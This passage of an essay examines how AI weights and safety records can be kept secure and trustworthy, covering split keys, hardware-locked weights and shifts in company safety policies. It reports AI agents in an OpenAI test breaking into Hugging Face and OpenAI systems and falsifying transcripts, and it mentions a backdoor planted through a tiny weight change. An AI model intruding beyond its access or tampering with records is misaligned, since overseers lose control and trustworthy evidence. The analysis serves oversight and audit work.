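| Arrangement | Yearly chance of losing the key | Yearly chance that a thief gets it |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Five holders, each with the whole key | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 20 |
| Five shares, all needed | 1 in 20 | 1 in 10 billion |
| Five shares, any three enough | 1 in 101,500 | 1 in 101,500 |

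The last row is about a thousand times better than a single holder on both measures, but only if the holders fail independently. If all five work for Aldane, its managers can collect three shares by giving an order. Aldane could instead give two shares to its own staff and one each to a regulator, an escrow company and a foreign archive. Aldane then couldn't open the archived copy alone or make it unreadable by destroying its own shares. If Aldane went bankrupt, the three outsiders could restore the key without it, which would address Mowshowitz's concern.

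The holders have to combine their shares on some machine, and whoever controls that machine can steal the whole key, so they should use a clean one with no network connection. Each share needs its own digest, as does each piece of an erasure-coded file, so that the holders can find a faulty one.

Key splitting also helps with Häggström's dangerous model. If the holders destroy any three of the five shares, every encrypted copy becomes unreadable, wherever the drives are. Destroying the shares doesn't affect unencrypted copies on servers, and nobody can prove that a holder didn't secretly keep a copy of a share.

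A stolen encrypted copy may eventually become readable. ProtoThema describes the worry that intelligence services already collect encrypted data to read once they have the technology, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later". Aldane can encrypt its remaining copies with a newer method, but the thief would still have the copy encrypted with the old one. If decryption took ten years, most stolen models would be far less valuable by then, though a model with dangerous knowledge of weapons might still do harm.

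### Keys that a developer can withhold

A developer may want to give a customer a copy of the weights but keep control of it. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes the Weight Custody Manifest, which the company OPAQUE released for this purpose in 2026. The weights stay encrypted until the customer's machines meet conditions the developer has signed.

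1. The customer's program asks a key broker for a challenge, a value that works only once.
2. The processor signs a report that links the challenge to a measurement of the program and to a temporary key for that launch. Where the conditions require it, the graphics processor supplies evidence too.
3. The broker checks the signatures and certificates, and checks that the evidence is recent and that nobody has revoked it.
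4. If everything matches, the broker sends the decryption key in a form that only that program can open. Otherwise it sends nothing.

If the conditions later change, the developer can withdraw access. Suppose Aldane supplies Heron to a government data centre and then learns that intruders have taken over the centre's machines. Aldane can tell the broker to refuse the next request, but it can't take back weights that the intruders have already copied from the program's memory.

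OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. The public test suite is weaker evidence because its 91 checks use made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the graphics processor. OPAQUE also acknowledges that a broker can't distinguish genuine signatures from those of an attacker who has extracted a signing key from the hardware.

For a long-term archive, the power to withhold keys is also a risk. If Aldane ran the only broker and went bankrupt, every customer's encrypted copy could become useless on the same day. Aldane could also cut off an investigator who was about to find something embarrassing. A custodian's copy should therefore have a separate key, split among holders whom Aldane doesn't control.

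### Choosing where the copies go

The value of another copy depends on how hard it is to steal. Suppose each online copy has a 1% yearly chance of loss and a 0.5% yearly chance of theft, and that these events are all independent. A second copy cuts the chance of losing the model from 1% to 0.01% and roughly doubles the chance of theft, to 1%. It is worthwhile unless theft is more than about twice as bad as loss. A third copy adds about as much theft risk again but cuts the chance of loss by only about 0.01 percentage points, so it makes sense only if loss is at least about 50 times as bad as theft.

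If the second copy is offline and encrypted, a thief needs both the drive and three shares of the key. Using the same 0.5% for the drive and the figures in the table above for the key, the chance that a thief gets both in a given year is about 1 in 20 million. That chance would be much higher if an insider could obtain both, but the copy would still add far less risk than one on a live server.

| Arrangement | Loss | Theft | Speed of recovery |
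|---|---|---|---|
| Online replicas | Survive broken disks, but one command can delete them all | Highest risk, because intruders can reach them over a network | 35 seconds for heron-chat-4bit at a gigabyte per second |
| Offline encrypted copies | Survive a mistaken command, but not a lost key or unnoticed decay | Low risk if the drives and the key are in different hands | Probably hours or days, to fetch the drives and gather the key holders |
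| Outside custody | Survives Aldane's bankruptcy and its managers' decisions | Adds another organisation to attack; lower risk if others hold the key | Probably days or longer, depending on the agreement |

For most models it releases, Aldane could sensibly keep the online copies it needs for daily work, one offline encrypted copy under separate administrators, and one encrypted copy with an outside custodian. When Aldane retires Heron, it could delete the online copies and keep the other two. A model as dangerous as Häggström's might justify keeping only one offline copy with a deletion date, or no copy at all.

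Better evidence could change this advice. The loss and theft rates above are only examples, because developers don't publish how often they lose checkpoints or catch someone trying to copy weights. They could report both to a regulator in confidence. Online replicas would be enough to prevent most losses if those came from single broken disks, but the offline copy and the split key would matter most if mistaken commands and lost keys caused more losses than broken disks did.

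An outside team could also search a developer's systems for copies missing from its inventory. If the team found 30 copies of a model and the inventory listed only three, deleting the other 27 would reduce the risk of theft far more than giving up a backup. The same team could run a restoration test on a retired model, starting with three key holders chosen at random.

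## Whether safety evidence stays complete and tied to the right model

An outside custodian could keep Heron's weights intact for ten years and still not know whether the test reports stored with them describe those weights, or whether Aldane handed over every report. Developers mostly answer such doubts with their own version histories. They date their safety policies and system cards, keep some old versions online, and list what they changed. Critics object that developers decide which changes to list.

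Developers sometimes record things that make them look bad. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks. Anthropic (2026) still lists the failures it found, including a round of tests that finished three days late and tests that left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. Outsiders would have struggled to discover either failure. In the same update, though, Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six.

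In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher argues that the problem is the arrangement more than the people, because a company that gains from a release also defines "safe enough" and decides whether the model meets that standard. A complete version history would not change this, but it would let outsiders see when the standard changed.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

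A safety case starts with a *claim*, such as "Heron will not help the public make nerve agents". The *evidence* might be a report that Heron refused all 300 requests in a test. The *argument* is the reason the evidence supports the claim, for example that the 300 requests resemble what a real attacker would try. If they don't, the claim has no support, even if the report is accurate, signed and logged. Someone who understands the subject has to judge the argument, since it can't be checked with a digest.

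A stranger also has to be able to tell exactly what each piece of evidence covers. Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, sets out the details that evidence should carry before anyone acts on it. Koch calls the design the Assurance Spine and wrote it for software, firmware and circuit boards, but most of it suits AI models too:

| Detail | Example for Heron's refusal test |
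|---|---|
| Claim | heron-chat-4bit refuses dangerous requests |
| Result | Pass, fail, error or unknown |
| Subject | Digest of heron-chat-4bit |
| Rules in force | Digest of the test plan and the pass mark |
| Source | Aldane's test program, version 3, and what it is able to establish |
| Independence | Same team, separate team or outside organisation |
| Integrity | Digest of the report and the tester's signature |
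| What would make it out of date | New weights, a new version of the test, new standing instructions to the model |

A signature on a safety record does not prove that the record applies to the current model. Koch points out that a correct test can belong to the wrong version of a file, and that an authentic approval can refer to an earlier file or set of rules. A list of components shows what went into a system but does not give anyone permission to use it.

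Under Koch's rules, a source can't vouch for more than it is able to establish. Suppose Aldane's policy accepts the refusal claim only with evidence of three properties:

```
the claim needs:          exact weights, agreed topics, independent tester
Aldane's own test gives:  exact weights, agreed topics
outside report gives:     exact weights, independent tester
```

The two reports together cover everything. If Aldane also claimed that its own test report was independent, the report would fail the strict version of the rules, because an internal test program can't establish independence. Using a second AI model as a reviewer doesn't make the review organisationally independent either.

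Under another rule, a claim stays blocked if one report supports it and another contradicts it, so a pass can't cancel a failure. Koch also freezes the pass mark and other criteria once testing begins, so Aldane couldn't ease them within the same round of testing after Heron failed in March. Both rules would have caught the switch to the June report, but only if the March report was still in the registry. Once Aldane's managers delete it, no report contradicts the June pass and the claim goes through.

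Koch acknowledges that the published software handles only made-up test scenarios and that nobody has shown it reduces errors in real projects. The design also does not cover fraudulent decisions by people authorized to make them, which is the danger from Aldane's management.

### A model that changes after its tests

In September, Aldane fine-tunes heron-chat on hospital notes so that it summarises patient records better, and compresses the result into heron-med-4bit. The safety case for releasing Heron had rested on six smaller claims. Some of them carry over and some don't:

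| Claim about Heron | Evidence | Support for the same claim about heron-med-4bit |
|---|---|---|
| It refuses dangerous requests | Refusal test of heron-chat-4bit | None until someone repeats the test |
| It can't give expert help with biological weapons | Ability test of heron-chat-4bit | None; the medical training makes a new test more urgent |
| Its training data contained no stolen records | Search of the training data | Covers the old data only; the hospital notes need their own search |
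| A separate filter blocks requests about weapons | Test of the filter on a fixed list of requests | Still good if the same filter stands in front of the new model |
| Thieves can't easily copy its weights | Security audit of the servers | Still good if the new files are on the audited servers |
| Management approved the release | Signed approval of heron-chat-4bit's digest | None, because the approval covers only that file |

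The main claim, that the model is safe enough to release, depends on all six, so it lacks adequate support until Aldane repeats two tests, searches the hospital notes and obtains a new approval. The old records remain correct for heron-chat-4bit.

The size of a change to a model's weights is a poor guide to its effect on safety. Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted a backdoor with only a tiny change to the weights, so Aldane's engineers can't assume that a short round of fine-tuning had little effect.

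After a change, Koch sorts evidence into four groups: unchanged, in need of rechecking, stale, and unknown. A developer may reuse only evidence whose dependencies it knows to be unchanged. If Aldane never recorded whether its filter reads the model's replies as well as users' requests, it can't tell whether new weights affect the filter, so it has to retest it. Aldane therefore benefits from keeping good metadata, because each missing detail means more testing.

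### Keeping a safety case up to date

If a full set of tests takes ten days and Aldane releases a new version every week, the testers will never catch up. Tracing what each piece of evidence depends on reduces the work, since some evidence stays valid after each change. The alternative is to reassess everything at fixed intervals and do extra work when something important happens.

Anthropic has chosen the second approach. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers some internal models and every model in public use on a stated date, which can be no more than 30 days before publication. It must give each model's test results and safeguards, although Anthropic can analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. It must also describe any important departure from the safeguards in the previous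 report.

Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. A rule like this might not cover Heron-med-4bit. If the fine-tuning made it worse at refusing but no more capable, a developer could wait up to six months to reassess it, unless a system card covered the change sooner. A better rule would also apply whenever a safeguard became weaker.

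The policy is stronger on missing information. Anthropic must acknowledge each redaction in the public report and try to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted text. If a model can automate AI research to a set degree and the redactions hide important information, an outside reviewer must see nearly everything and may publish disagreements. Anthropic's executives, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust (an outside body that advises on the policy) decide whether the redactions are serious enough to require this review. The trust can also ask for a review at other times.

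### The changed ASL-4 commitment

A developer revises a document openly if it keeps the old version available, marks what changed, and gives a date and a reason. If the developer revises it silently, readers can find the changes only if somebody saved the old text. A dispute over Anthropic's policy in May 2025 concerned a case somewhere between the two.

Anthropic grades its safeguards by AI Safety Level (ASL). In September 2023 it promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections as a precaution. Lovely (2025), in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, accused the company of releasing the model without keeping that promise.

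Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. It pointed to the old versions on its website and its formal process for changes, which requires board approval. After the article appeared, the company added that its current policy did define the abilities that would require ASL-4. Lovely answered that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests meant to detect those abilities early, and that the current policy did not include detailed ones. Lovely also corrected the article, because Anthropic's website linked to a marked-up comparison of versions that discussed the change.

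The documents show when the promise went:

| Date | Document | What happened to the commitment |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Version 1.0 | Anthropic promises to define ASL-4 before it reaches ASL-3 |
| October 2024 | Version 2.0 | Anthropic stops fixing its tests in advance, and promises to add the ASL-4 thresholds later |
| March 31, 2025 | Version 2.1, changelog | Anthropic drops the commitment and calls it needlessly complex |
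| March 31, 2025 | Website, summary of version 2.1 | Anthropic announces a new commitment to review its thresholds, without mentioning the one it dropped |
| May 2025 | Release of Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic applies ASL-3 protections |

The October 2024 text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and the changelog in the March 2025 version both support the company's main defence, that it disclosed the change and gave a reason before the model came out. "Quietly" is still a fair description of how the website handled the change, because the summary there mentioned the new promise but not the loss of the old one. The change also came less than two months before the release that would have tested the old promise, and a changelog can't show whether that release was the real reason.

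Anthropic's website links to marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 of its policy, but not for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0. A comparison would be of little use for 3.0, which was a complete rewrite, but it would have helped with 2.1. Smaller changes can also be missing from the changelog. In version 2.1, Anthropic promised to publish a revised policy before any changes took effect, while version 3.4 lets it publish on the same day. No changelog entry mentions this difference, although the entry for 3.0 links to a separate explanation of the rewrite.

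A company can weaken a policy as much by revising it openly as by revising it silently. Eight days before the Opus 4 release, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy removed sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security has to withstand. Anthropic disclosed this on its website and in the changelog, and Lovely considered it a more significant retreat than the ASL-4 change. In February, Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, which no longer commits the company to pause if it can't put the required safeguards in place. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company did not lower any of its existing safeguards.

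According to Gallagher, Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, explained that rewrite by saying the old rules created enormous pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, because finding one could force a costly slowdown. He didn't think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. Even so, a strict commitment gives a developer a motive to shade its test results, and protecting the text of the commitment doesn't remove that motive.

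In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous abilities, to allow for releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were divided, and that several praised the company for publishing the update. But Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, warns readers not to rely on OpenAI's list of changes, because it is incomplete. A partial list can mislead readers more than no list, since they may not look for changes it leaves out.

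### What a count of edits leaves out

Some revisions are plainly harmless. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-5.5 on April 23, 2026. According to a dated note on the page, reproduced by ConductAtlas (2026), OpenAI updated the card the next day with more information about safeguards for programmers' access to GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Readers can learn from the note when the card changed and on what subject, but they would need a copy from the first day to see exactly which sentences were new.

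ConductAtlas saves copies of companies' policies, compares the versions and publishes a digest of each. From September 4 to 7, 2026, it recorded at least six changes to three OpenAI safety documents: the system cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and the company's Frontier Governance Framework. The changes it describes concern links to other articles. According to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI GPT-5 System Card* (2026), the card's text about biological risks stayed the same.

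Automatic summaries can make such edits look worse than they are. ConductAtlas' summary of the September 4 edit to the GPT-5.5 card lists a link to a report on a recent security incident as removed. The site's own comparison of the two texts still shows the link in the new version, where it had only moved down the list because OpenAI had published something newer.

Severity ratings don't separate important edits from minor ones either. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Safety Standards* (2026) describes a May 24 edit in which OpenAI removed three sentences about safety testing and feedback from real use. The site rated this "low", the same as a changed link. The removal may have been harmless, since the shorter text still mentions internal tests and feedback. An outside archive makes it possible to compare the two versions, but somebody still has to read both to decide.

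### Evidence for a different model

The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks companies' safety policies, has found problems that comparing documents would not reveal. The clearest involves Google, which released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 on February 12, 2026. The new mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's policy calls for new risk tests after a material increase in performance.

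When the Midas Project asked about those tests, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. It later said it had done additional tests and that they confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro all along, while Google pointed to tests of Gemini 3 Pro.

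The inference is plausible but unproven. The same weights can score much higher if the provider allows more time for each answer, so the jump in the score doesn't show which model was running. If Google had logged the digest of the weights it tested, an auditor could have compared it with the digest of the weights behind Deep Think in a few minutes. Safety evidence should also include the settings used to run the model, because a test of Gemini 3 Pro in its ordinary mode might be weak evidence of how the same weights behave with far more time for each answer.

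The group's other findings mostly concern disputes over public evidence. xAI set a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a certain test. One week later, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and said the rule didn't apply to a model designed for coding. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex with a safety report that described activating the safeguards for the model's risk level. On page 29, the company acknowledged that these safeguards might not appear to meet its own standard. It blamed ambiguous wording in its policy, but two outside critics found the wording clear. Even perfect records would not have settled either dispute, because nobody outside the companies had the authority to decide it.

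### What METR was able to see at OpenAI

Most of the evidence for a safety case consists of internal records, which are harder to check than published documents and which outsiders rarely see. The best recent example of outside access followed an incident in July 2026, when AI agents in an OpenAI security test broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, learned in six days at OpenAI's offices.

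OpenAI set the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the data came from July 7 or later. The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each set of data. They couldn't question the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the scope and terms of the investigation. METR says at the start of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to the conclusions.

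OpenAI first gave METR's investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. When METR noted in a draft that this evidence was incomplete, OpenAI responded by inviting the team back and supplying 1,196 transcripts, using a simpler search for every agent that had posted or read messages on a shared board. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said the team understood only on the last day how the agents had organised themselves, according to The Indian Express. If METR had published after its first visit, its account would have been badly incomplete even if every transcript it relied on was genuine.

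METR also estimated how much was missing by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board, and captured a bit over 90% of the activity itself. The method works because the messages and the transcripts were separate records of the same events. However, both came from OpenAI, and the agents also communicated in other places.

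Some of the records were unreliable before METR received them. METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. It also couldn't rule out that agents had edited the message board, because they had gained administrator access to it before OpenAI copied it. Sending digests of the messages to an outside log every few minutes would have greatly reduced that doubt.

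The investigators had to use AI agents to read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. These agents made mistakes and often accepted the point of view of the agents they were studying. METR acknowledges that while editing, it considered whether a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators, though it stands by its findings. It took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

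Critics quoted in The Indian Express thought the investigation's scope was too narrow. Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, said it may have missed the most important part, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute pointed out that outside inspectors get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have secrets to protect. OpenAI replied that the collaboration set an important precedent, and it published its own report on the full two months, which METR did not check. OpenAI did set a precedent by handing over more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but no rule requires the next company to do the same.

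### Edited, false and withheld records

The four views give very different protection depending on what is wrong with the record:

| View | Record edited later | Record false from the start | Record withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer signatures | Catch other people's edits; catch the developer's only if someone kept the old signed copy | Identify who made the false claim | No help |
| Public log | Reveals that the record has changed | Fixes the date of the false record | Reveals a gap only if the developer had to log the test before starting it |
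| Outside custody | Reveals the change and recovers the original | Keeps the false record for later comparison | Helps if the testing system deposits every report automatically |
| Checking the model | Can show that the model no longer behaves as the record describes | Can contradict a false test result, but seldom a false account of training | Can find the hidden fault again, but not show that the developer knew of it |

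Later edits are the easiest to deal with. Together, a log and an archive would have shown exactly when Anthropic's ASL-4 promise disappeared and its original wording. Checking the model helps when a company changes its practice but not its documents. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, repeatedly tested models from OpenAI and DeepSeek on more than 400 social issues and detected unannounced changes in company policy.

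A signature or log entry only preserves the error in a record that was false from the start. The transcripts from OpenAI are a warning because an AI agent may be able to change a record before any person or program signs it. A developer should therefore record agents' actions on a separate system that the agents can't write to, and check the original record against it. An outsider who reruns one of Aldane's tests can expose a false score. Neither method helps much with a biased judgement, such as a finding that a model is "sufficiently far" from a dangerous ability, because two honest experts might disagree about it.

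Withheld records are the hardest to deal with, because a log or an archive helps only if somebody set it up before the test. Otherwise an auditor needs a second record of the same event. METR used one when it traced messages back to transcripts. Auditors could do the same with ordinary business records, because a safety test uses computers, staff time and sometimes an outside contractor, and each of those leaves records in a different department.

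### What would settle the question

Researchers could already check whether developers' own changelogs record changes to their published policies well enough. Two teams would read every version of the main companies' policies, without seeing the changelogs, and list the changes that weaken, strengthen or remove a commitment. They would then count how many of those changes each company had disclosed. If the companies had disclosed nearly all of them, an outside archive would be only an inexpensive precaution. If they had often left out the weakened commitments, regulators would have good reason to require a complete marked-up comparison with every revision.

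Internal test reports need an audit. An auditor could draw tests at random from a developer's computing records and ask for the report of each one. If 5% of the reports were missing, the chance of drawing 59 tests and finding every report would be about 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. Finding all 59 reports would therefore be fairly strong evidence that few were missing, provided the computing records were complete and the auditor drew the sample. It wouldn't rule out one deliberately hidden failure among hundreds of tests, so the auditor should also check every test from the weeks before a release.

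It is harder to guess how much old evidence is worth after fine-tuning, but it is easy to measure. Developers could pick a random sample of the models for which they reused earlier test results, run the full tests, and publish how often the conclusion changed. Koch has proposed a related trial in which reviewers receive correct evidence for the wrong file, out-of-date approvals, and passes that hide failures. Researchers would count how many of these get through and how many good releases the rules wrongly block. With those figures, Aldane would know whether heron-med-4bit needs two new tests or all of them.
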